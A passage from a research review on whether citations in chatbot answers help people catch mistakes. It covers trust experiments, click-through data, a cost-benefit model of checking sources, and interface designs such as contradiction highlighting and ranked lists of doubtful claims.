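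A much larger experiment, published in October 2026, found only small effects. *When Should I Trust This?* reports on 5,151 American adults who each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw small source icons under the answer, some saw icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, and others saw various indicators of the system's confidence or nothing extra.

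The answers were screenshots, so nobody could open the sources. This makes the study an unusually pure test of citations as a visual sign. On a five-point scale, participants gave answers with source icons alone an average accuracy rating of 3.79, compared with 3.66 for answers with a confidence percentage. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two designs differed reliably in perceived accuracy. Participants trusted answers with source icons more than answers with percentages, but ratings often did not differ from those for an answer with no indicator.

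People could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating the correct ones 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, a high-confidence message made answers seem more accurate than a low-confidence one did, by about the same amount for correct and wrong answers. People rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers and trusted them less. That may reflect sensible caution about health, but being cautious about all medical answers doesn't help people recognise one that gives a dangerous dose.

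Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the indicators no longer affected trust. This is reassuring for people who soon find out that an answer was wrong, such as someone running faulty code, but less so for people who act on an answer and never learn that it was wrong.

This experiment measured perceived accuracy and trust without requiring participants to act on the answer. Each participant judged only one answer, so it is impossible to calculate how well individuals told correct answers from wrong ones. An interview study in the same paper suggests why sources might still matter in everyday use. One of its eight participants thought that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

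### When more trust is justified

If a system cites sources more often when it is right, readers have reason to trust an answer more when it has a citation, even if they don't open it. As with the agreeing pages in the previous section, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often correct answers have citations than wrong answers do.

Readers are right to trust an answer slightly more when they see such a citation. But if the system cites something for every answer, the presence of a citation provides no evidence about which answers are correct.

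Experience with different systems could also make people trust citations. Retrieved passages made ChatGPT's explanations much more accurate in Si and colleagues' experiment, so someone who has used chatbots with and without web search may have learned, correctly, that answers with sources tend to be better. But this rule can fail within a single system. Google's health summaries, for example, scored no higher with citations than without them.

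Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, added citations without changing the answers, which is the right way to isolate the effect of citations on trust. But this design also removes any link between citations and accuracy that people may have noticed elsewhere. Participants could not have known that the link was gone, so their additional trust may have been a reasonable habit that did not help them in the experiment. Mishra and colleagues' study of agreement between an AI's verdicts had the same problem.

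Some evidence suggests that sources can make people more discerning. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps of its analysis, shown in a floating window. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. This is the effect designers want, though the study found it in ratings of accuracy rather than in decisions. The citations probably helped because people could easily see the steps behind each claim.

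According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that verifiable sources reduce reliance on wrong answers and support appropriate reliance on correct ones. Participants could check the sources, so the result does not show how citations affect reliance when people don't open them.

Researchers could separate these effects by varying the answer and the citation independently. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of doctors using a system that cites medical literature, proposes showing both correct and wrong recommendations under each of four conditions: no citation, supporting evidence, evidence merely on the same topic, and contradicting evidence. The study could not separate the effects itself because it rated how well citations supported the advice instead of varying it.

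With decisions to accept or reject each answer, H and F would show whether citations improve judgement or just make people more accepting. It would also help to prevent half of the participants from opening the sources. If citations work only as a sign of credibility, the results should look roughly like this, compared with answers that have no citation:

| What the cited page does | If people cannot open it | If people open and understand it |
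|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | H and F rise | H and F rise |
| Covers the topic but not the claim | H and F rise by the same amounts | The rise shrinks or disappears |
| Contradicts the answer | H and F rise by the same amounts | H and F fall |

Supporting citations could raise F even among careful readers, because a cited page can contain the same mistake as the answer, as in GopherCite's strawberry example. Contradicting citations would help most with wrong answers, but a mistaken or outdated page could also lead people to reject a correct answer. How much checking helps overall would depend on how often each kind of page appears in real use.

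To test whether people's trust is justified, the experiment would also have to vary how informative citations are. For one group, answers with citations might be correct 90% of the time and those without 60%. For another, both kinds might be correct 75% of the time. Everyone would learn the right answer after each decision. If only the first group continued to favour answers with citations, people would be adjusting to the evidence, but if the second group did so too, they would be following a habit that no longer helped them.

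Such an experiment would need about 1,500 independent judgements of wrong answers for each kind of citation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in F from 40% to 45%. That is more than six times as many ratings as Łajewska and colleagues collected for each combination.

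## When people open and read the sources

A cited page can expose a wrong answer only if someone opens it, and people seldom do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on browsing data that 900 American adults let an app record in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

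The 1% may be slightly low, because Pew reran the searches in April to see what each summary cited and collected only the first three links, so it will have missed some clicks. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be low. The gap between 8% and 15% needs more caution, because Google summarises questions and long searches more often than short ones, and people may click less on those anyway. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen avoided this problem by randomly giving 1,000 people Google with or without summaries. The summaries cut clicks by 40%, according to MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*.

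People give much higher figures when asked. In an Ipsos survey for British publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The figure was 34% for Google searches with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search answers.

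The survey figures are shares of people, while Pew's is a share of visits, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, if a third of people consistently clicked, the logs should show far more than 1%. Respondents probably remember the occasions when they cared about the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which recorded click rates fell in between. The rate was about 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of any system tested.

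### What an unopened link can mean

Some people leave links unopened because they trust the source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on interviews that Northwestern University researchers conducted with 20 people who use AI for news. Interviewees looked through the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking. Some called this a "transitive property," reasoning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI told them.

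People skip sources for reasons other than trust, so a low click rate doesn't measure over-reliance. Some don't care enough to check, or already know the answer and only wanted a reminder. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of users saw no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about as many saw no need when they completely distrusted it. Pew found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one, but it's unclear from the logs whether they were satisfied or had given up.

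Click counts also leave out people who check an answer by searching again instead of following the link. This is common, at least among people trying to get an answer right.

### Weighing the effort against the gain

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh, perhaps without noticing, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain by getting it right. They accept the AI's answer when the effort looks too great.

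For a cited source, this comes down to a simple comparison. Let q be the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, r the chance that opening the source would correct a wrong answer, V the value of that correction, and C the effort. Leaving aside the risk that the source is itself misleading, it is worth opening when

q × r × V > C.

Suppose acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, and reading the source takes 2 minutes and reveals half of all mistakes. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake expects checking to save 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 minute, which is less than the time it takes. At a 30% chance, the expected saving is 3 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

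People are therefore likely to check sources more when a mistake would be more serious for them and when they have more doubt about the answer. Difficulty can increase or reduce checking. A hard question may make the reader more doubtful, but a source that is difficult to understand takes longer to read and is less likely to resolve that doubt.

Adding more sources should make little difference. If pages always agree with correct answers, and the first page agrees with this one, the doubtful reader's estimate of the chance of a mistake falls from 30% to about 18%. Reading a second page of the same kind would then save less than 2 minutes on average, so the reader stops after one. A long list might even reassure people enough that they don't open any of the sources.

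### Tests with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the path the system proposed. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake, much as in Fok and Weld's example.

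When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. Another experiment gave the path as a written list of turns. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with a path drawn on the maze, and about as many as with no path. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

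Over-reliance also fell when the reward for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see the path. They gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

The results fit the account well, but tracing a path is an unusually good way to check an answer. The path always exposed a mistake, and people could see it without leaving the page, but someone who follows a citation doesn't know in advance whether the source will settle the question. The experiments also recorded which suggestions people accepted, not whether they had looked at the path.

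Evidence on whether people check sources more when the stakes are higher comes mostly from what they say they do. Many people in the Reuters Institute survey said they verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. The news users interviewed at Northwestern said they turn to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories. Both findings fit the prediction, but people overstate how often they click, and may do so most on subjects where checking seems responsible.

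### Why people skip the sources

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) observed 21 people who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Each participant used Google and one of three answer engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat), which search the web and write a cited answer. Participants thought aloud while asking questions about their own field and about matters of public debate.

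Participants clicked on an average of 0.8 to 1.3 sources with the answer engines and 3.8 with Google. Much of that gap is to be expected, because people usually have to open a search result to get an answer. The researchers encouraged participants to explore the links, so people may click less in ordinary use.

Fourteen of the 21 participants complained about the extra work of verifying answers. One called comparing the answer with the website "an additional step which no one wants to do", and would rather have gone to the website in the first place. Another pointed out that a citation doesn't show which part of the source the answer came from.

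Other participants didn't doubt the answers enough to check the sources. One assumed that any citation was valid and said, "I don't verify it". Another was convinced by the confident wording without looking at the source, but had second thoughts after seeing how bad the source was. All 21 participants were experts, and several asked about subjects they knew well. All of them found citations that didn't support the answer. People who know less about a subject would have fewer reasons to be suspicious.

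The debate questions tested more directly whether doubt leads people to open sources. Venkit and colleagues first asked people for their opinions, then had them ask questions that leaned one way or the other, such as why zoos should exist or why they should not. People clicked on an average of 0.5 sources when the question matched their view and 1.7 when it went against it. They may have doubted the unwelcome answers more, or they may have been looking for faults in them.

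Either way, this habit leaves some poor answers unchecked. In a later automated test of the same three engines, 50% to 80% of answers to debate questions gave only one side, usually the side the question favoured. So people whose questions lean towards their own opinion will often get a one-sided answer that they are unlikely to check.

### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made it easy for people to check a chatbot's answers and recorded who did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that could search the web. Three answers were wrong. Every answer had working links, a button opened a Google search for the question, and people could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

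Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Which question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked. People may settle on a general policy about checking, based on how much they trust chatbots and how much effort they are willing to make. The results don't fit well with the idea that they weigh up each answer separately.

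The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. Most people who checked its answers ignored the citations and ran their own search. If people do the same at home, counts of clicks on citations greatly understate how often they check. Searching independently can help when the cited page supports a wrong answer.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit ordinary websites, and people were more likely to visit them for questions they considered too hard for the chatbot. Both findings fit the prediction that doubt leads people to check, as does the lower trust among people who checked citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. But checking may instead have caused the doubt. Yazan and colleagues measured perceived difficulty after each question and trust at the end, when someone who had looked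 up the answers and found half of them wrong would have had good reason to report little trust.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answer. If this holds for a system that is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten checks will confirm the answer. Someone who learns from this will check less and less. In the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode monthly finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40% of daily users, although daily users may differ in other ways.

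Better displays of uncertainty might help people focus their checking on wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain the system was about its answer as a whole checked outside sources more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But one participant who saw a different display of uncertainty did not verify the answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

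### Sources, explanations and contradictions compared

The study by Kim and colleagues, discussed earlier in connection with self-contradicting explanations, is also the most informative test of whether sources help people catch mistakes. The researchers began by watching 16 people each ask ChatGPT three questions. ChatGPT first gave a wrong answer in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them.

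The participants then repeated the same questions after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, including requests for sources. Over both rounds, people who checked the sources rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer in favour of the right one in 7 cases and still agreed with a wrong answer in 4. In a question about doubling grains of rice across the squares of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only after checking the sources.

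In the main experiment, each of the 308 participants saw eight questions, drawn from 12 that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Each question had two possible answers and came with a reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, though nobody told the participants this. Replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The results were as follows, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

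| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Discernment (d′) | Acceptance tendency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The correct answers were surprising, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever Theta told them. Sources mainly helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones and hardly changed how willing they were to accept answers in general, which is what a designer would want from evidence.

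The improvement started from a very low level, though. With sources alone, people decided correctly 52.6% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. They caught 31.8% of the wrong answers with only the sources, but only 23.1% when they also had an explanation. Perhaps a satisfying explanation gave them less reason to look further. They also clicked slightly less often with an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

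People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. One self-contradicting reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Because so few explanations contradicted themselves, part of the difference in acceptance may come from differences between the questions.

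### How much of the benefit came from clicking

People opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where they could. Their habits differed sharply, as in Yazan and colleagues' study. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source and 45 did so every time. People opened sources about as often when the answer was correct as when it was wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) |
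|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Sources opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People who opened a source did better on both right and wrong answers, with a d′ of about 0.6, compared with roughly 0 for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Those who opened a source still accepted most of the wrong answers, so evidently opening a page didn't ensure that they found the relevant line and understood it.

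Sources lowered the overall acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points. Opening the links can explain a little over half of that, even if everyone who clicked would otherwise have accepted wrong answers at the average rate. The rest comes from cases where nobody opened a link. That part is small enough to be chance, but some people may also have learned something from the web addresses or thought harder because they knew they could check.

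The people who clicked the links took 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1 and were right 60.1% of the time instead of 49.2%. If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took about nine minutes of checking. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so it was reasonable to ignore the links on a trivia question. Spending nine minutes to avoid a wrong drug dose would be well worth it.

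### Why sources did not make wrong answers more convincing

Sources raised trust here, as visible citations did in other experiments even when people didn't open them. When sources appeared, people's rating of how well Theta justified its wrong answers rose from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but the share of those answers they accepted fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources make mistakes more believable. Some of the apparent conflict with Ding and colleagues and with Li and Aral may therefore come from measuring trust instead of decisions.

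The pages were also good enough for people to spot the mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Afterwards, 45 people commented that they had chosen a different answer from Theta's when the sources conflicted with it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, someone who opened a randomly assigned page could have learned that the citation was irrelevant, but not what the right answer was.

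This test is favourable to sources because the pages had not caused the errors. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why the wrong option was correct, and got the links by giving Perplexity the same request. When a system makes a mistake on its own, the page it cites may also mislead the reader, as the sentence about baseball teams did. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

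### When reading more pages does not help

Yazan and colleagues chose questions of this more difficult kind, on which websites disagree or partly match the wording, because current chatbots answered most easier ones correctly. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a later study of Asian elephants became better known, and many pages list elephants as the first. The chatbot wrongly answered elephants, and a person who checked could easily find a page that confirmed it.

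People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people stopped looking once one page agreed with the chatbot. That would fit the prediction about the number of sources, but the study did not vary how many sources people had.

The lack of a benefit is less certain than it looks, because the statistical model controlled for two ratings that people gave after checking. They rated their confidence in their answers and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. Someone who looked up an answer and found that the chatbot was wrong might therefore rate the question as too hard for it. The model would then attribute the correct decision to the rating, and the search that led to the rating would appear to have had no effect.

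Some of the marking is also disputable. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers marked 2009, in France, as correct and 2000, in Estonia, as wrong, although they acknowledge that the answer depends on what counts as recognition. A careful reader could have checked several good sources and still been marked wrong.

People who consulted other AI tools more than average answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting such tools as an alternative way to check answers. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted these tools more than they usually did. People who use several AI tools may therefore simply be more accurate to begin with. A second tool can also make the same mistake as the first.

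The researchers also gave about half the participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and enthusiastic language. Its tone had no detectable effect on how often people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers. The estimated effect on correct answers was almost as large, though not quite statistically significant, so warmth probably made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

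## Interfaces that make checking easier

To check an answer against a source, a reader has to find the relevant line, read it, compare it with the answer, and notice anything that counts against the answer. Many people skip this because it takes effort, so designers have tried to shorten the steps. A few designs helped people catch errors, but others only made checking faster or more pleasant.

### What chatbots offer now

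*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, published in April 2026, covers 1,517 references that nine conversational systems gave for 30 questions in July 2025. All nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, placed references within the answer. Six also placed them in a sidebar, and five at the foot of the answer. Users could click on references in every system and hover over them for a preview in seven. Three systems had a highlighting function, but it was for quoting or citing selected text, not for marking evidence.

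These displays mainly help readers reach the source faster. Readers usually still have to find the right line on the page, and they may have many pages to open. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and Claude always gave ten, though DeepSeek averaged only 2.1.

### Links from each number to the data

When the source is a table, a system can link every number in its text to the cell it came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, did this for summaries of basketball games. The language model writes the name of the field that contains a player's score, rather than the score itself, and a program fills in the value. When readers hover over the number, they see what it refers to, and the matching cell lights up in the table. This saves them a long search, because the data for one game had 644 fields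 on average.

Searching the table for matching numbers afterwards works badly because many cells contain the same number. In a sample of 20 games, at most 46% of the links made that way were correct, compared with over 99% of the model's own links.

A link can also expose a mistake. In one practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points, although he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

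In the experiment, 60 people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the researchers made by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. People took 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 minutes without, but they were no better with links at telling whether a summary contained an error. They felt slightly more confident with links, at 4.63 on a five-point scale compared with 4.44 without.

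With at most 120 judgements of each kind, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The result still makes sense, because both conditions showed the whole table and rewarded each right answer, so people without links could find the same cells by searching longer.

The links also cover only the values. If a summary gives the right score but wrongly calls the game a comfortable win, every link will look correct.

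### Quoting and rewriting

Comparing an answer with a written source takes more work because the answer may word a fact differently. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how much time this adds. They had GPT-4 answer questions in several ways from the same sources. A quoted answer joins verbatim quotations with a few linking words. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but keeps all their content. A condensed answer leaves things out and draws conclusions that follow from the quotations. A free answer may also add claims that have no source.

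One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations about the films and their directors, and readers had to work out the answer from them. The condensed answer began with "No" and named an Argentine and a British director.

The study's 31 raters judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence. They took over 40% longer for paraphrases than for quotations. They only had to check that a quotation was not taken out of context, but for a paraphrase they also had to compare the meaning.

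When GPT-4 wrote the answer without sources and another program added citations afterwards, checking took about three times as long as it did for quotations. These answers averaged 3.14 citations per sentence, compared with 1.19 in quoted answers, so raters had more to read. But Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than any that GPT-4 had written from sources. Raters may have spent the time looking for support that wasn't there, since only 15% of Gemini's sentences had full support.

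Raters found rewritten answers more useful than quotations. Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the statements that most need checking and rewriting the rest. They did not test whether quotations help people catch wrong answers. Quotations are easier to compare with a source, but a system can still leave out a sentence that would change the reader's mind.

### Reading less of the source

A tool can also save time by giving people less to read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, both the three matching paragraphs and the model's explanation did this, but people missed far more errors with the explanation than with the paragraphs or the full article.

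Irons and colleagues relate this to earlier research on automation, which found that automating the search for information often helps people, but automating the decision makes them less likely to notice errors. People given the paragraphs didn't have to search but still had to make the judgement themselves, whereas the explanation usually came with a judgement they could simply accept.

The problem didn't show up in people's ratings. They found the paragraphs and the explanation equally easy to use, and both were less work than the full article. They also trusted the two about equally (5.5 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale). But people who read the explanation put more trust in the AI system that had extracted the details (5.4, compared with 4.3 for those who read the paragraphs), although the details were equally accurate in both groups.

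The groups differed less in the share of answers they accepted when the answers were short details, such as a study's location, than when they were lists or summaries.

### Marking the evidence against an answer

A reader who finds a line that supports the answer may stop looking, even if another document contradicts it. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to prevent this. When the reader clicks on a sentence in the answer, supporting sentences in the sources turn green and contradicting ones turn red.

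Chu and colleagues tested it in an experiment with 30 people, after registering their hypotheses. Each person checked 15 answers, about five each with the plain documents, with only the green highlights, and with both colours. The answers contained 35 sentences, and people decided whether to cite each one unchanged or leave it out. The documents supported all 35 sentences but also contradicted 20 of them. The researchers counted leaving those 20 out as the right decision.

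The results were as follows, with d′ calculated from the published rates:

| Shown with the answer | Uncontradicted sentences kept (H) | Contradicted sentences kept (F) | Discernment (d′) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 73.0% | 72.1% | 0.03 | 114 seconds |
| Green highlights | 77.6% | 76.6% | 0.03 | 91 seconds |
| Green and red highlights | 85.8% | 48.1% | 1.12 | 117 seconds |

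With the documents alone, people kept contradicted sentences about as often as other sentences, so they seem to have missed most of the contradictions. Green highlights saved time but did not help people notice more contradictions. Chu and colleagues suspect that green highlights made the evidence look complete, much as ordinary highlights made students accept more wrong answers. However, the small rise in F could be chance. With both green and red highlights, people left out just over half of the contradicted sentences. The fall in F was statistically reliable, but the rise in H was not.

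The highlights in this experiment were correct by construction because they came from human annotators rather than from the program that Chu and colleagues had built to find such sentences. The program did well on contradictions that annotators had written for the dataset, but it found only 18 of the 24 natural ones in the test documents. If it missed a quarter of the contradictions, and people treated the missed ones as they did when they had only green highlights, they would leave out about 45% of the contradicted sentences instead of 52%. Misplaced red highlights could also lead them to drop sound sentences.

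The task also differed from catching wrong answers. Natural contradictions were rare, so annotators wrote about 97% of those in the dataset and added them to the sources as new documents. In one example, the answer correctly says that a drug treats acute myeloid leukaemia, but another document, apparently one of the added ones, says that regulators approved it for a different leukaemia. The study's scoring would count it as an error if someone trusted the genuine document and kept the correct sentence. This may be one reason people kept nearly half of the contradicted sentences even with the contradictions marked in red.

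### Following a claim through its sources

Sometimes a cited paper has no evidence of its own and relies on earlier studies. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets readers trace a citation step by step back to those studies. Clicking on a cited sentence splits it into single claims. Choosing a claim displays coloured bars showing how many excerpts are for and against it, from all the sources cited in the answer. The reader can jump from an excerpt to the highlighted passage in the original paper, which appears with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim. If the excerpt cites other research, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from those papers.

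Fifteen graduate and medical students tried this design and a chat program that answered questions about the same papers. With each tool, they had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim, and then rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used rated the factual correctness of the rewritten claims at an average of 4.13 after the new design and 3.07 after the chat program. The students opened excerpts in the original papers a median of 20 times with the new design, but opened a median of two papers with the chat program. One student said that scrolling through the chat program's answers "funneled me into agreement".

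Students also recalled more of the evidence with the new interface, answering 51% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 17% without it. That comparison is less fair, because the researchers had based the questions on excerpts shown in the new interface.

Correcting an overstated claim is close to catching an error, but the students never had to accept or reject an answer. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked them a multiple-choice question about how well the evidence justified the claim, but report no results for it. The study also used only two claims, one about recommendation algorithms and one about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas. Both required students to weigh several studies, so the benefit may be smaller for simple facts.

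GPT-5.1 had extracted and sorted the excerpts. A doctoral student examined all 113 excerpts that participants might see and agreed with 73.5% of the model's "supporting" labels. Most of the other excerpts labelled as supporting were relevant to the claim but contained no specific evidence for it. Every excerpt labelled as contradicting the claim did contradict it.

The program was less reliable at separating direct evidence from references to other work. Only 36.4% of the excerpts it labelled as direct support contained original data or results, and 40.0% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation. The bars could therefore make a claim look better supported than it is.

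The design is still far from ready for everyday use. The program is too slow for current answer engines, and the researchers had to find some of the earlier studies by hand. The program also starts with the sources that the answer cites, so an uneven selection will make the bars uneven too.

### Choosing what to check

A long answer may contain more claims than anyone has time to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts, which can be a single date, a whole sentence or a supposed connection between two events. For each part, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search. The ranking relies partly on a second program, which uses signals recorded while the model was writing to estimate whether a claim has support.

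Eighteen people each checked two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. They imagined that they were preparing the answers for a teammate and could check only five items in each, for instance by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. They used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the task less demanding.

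People judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called every item wrong would have scored about 97%. People therefore missed at least a quarter of the errors they checked with U-Lens.

They may still have caught more errors overall with U-Lens because they chose better items. If they judged sound and faulty items equally well, they caught about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and about 2 with the labels.

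The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers avoided nearly flawless answers. With a more accurate model, fewer claims would be wrong, so a larger share of the items on the list would probably be false alarms.

The list also affects what people read. Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. But six worried about reading in fragments, and one of them admitted not reading the unmarked text "very carefully". Readers could therefore be more likely to miss errors that the tool doesn't mark.

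### Faster checking and better checking

The time savings and the gains in error detection mostly came from different designs:

| Design | Compared with | Time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from numbers to data (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | No links | 21% less | About the same |
| Quotations (Worledge and colleagues) | Paraphrases | About 30% less | Not measured |
| Three paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | 28% less | 81% instead of 74%, possibly chance |
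| Model's explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Full article | 45% less | 41% instead of 74% |
| Green highlights (Chu and colleagues) | Documents only | 21% less | 23% instead of 28%, possibly chance |
| Green and red highlights (Chu and colleagues) | Documents only | About the same | 52% instead of 28% |
| Unfolding citations (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | Chat program | Fixed at ten minutes | Not measured, but better rewritten claims |
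| Ranked list of doubts (Mei and colleagues) | Labels on sentences | 23% less | Probably more, through better choice of items |

For the study by Chu and colleagues, the last column counts contradicted sentences that people left out. Red highlights brought the clearest gain but saved no time compared with the plain documents. Chu and colleagues think people spent the extra time examining conflicts they would otherwise have missed. The documents were short, so highlights might also save time in longer ones.

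In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, users saved the most time with the model's explanation but also missed the most errors. A designer who measured only speed and ease of use would have rated the explanation at least as highly as the paragraphs.

### Would people check more often?

Faster checking could still reduce errors if it led more people to check. The earlier comparison of effort and gain gives a rough idea of how much faster it would have to be. Suppose again that a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and that reading the source reveals half of all mistakes. If reading takes two minutes, checking saves time on average only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%.

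The links to data cut checking time by a fifth, which lowers that threshold to 16%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a mistake would still have no reason to check. If checking took a third of the time, as it did for quotations compared with answers that had citations added afterwards, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and that person would check.

Most of these experiments could not show whether people would check more, because checking was part of the task. Irons and colleagues even excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting information.

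The survey of nine systems included a small study in which 12 students were free to ignore the references. In every system, the students hovered over references more often than they clicked them. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time, nearly twice as often as they clicked. People seem to prefer the easier action, though the preview they see when hovering may contain too little to reveal a mistake. Most of the students' satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, even though they rarely looked at the sources.

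*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, describes a larger experiment that tested whether people would use a button to check an answer. In it, 477 people asked a question of an AI health assistant that always gave misinformation, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. The assistant's style was also more conversational for some people than for others.

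McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people considered the more conversational assistant more credible. A warning icon alone was not enough to counter this, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked.

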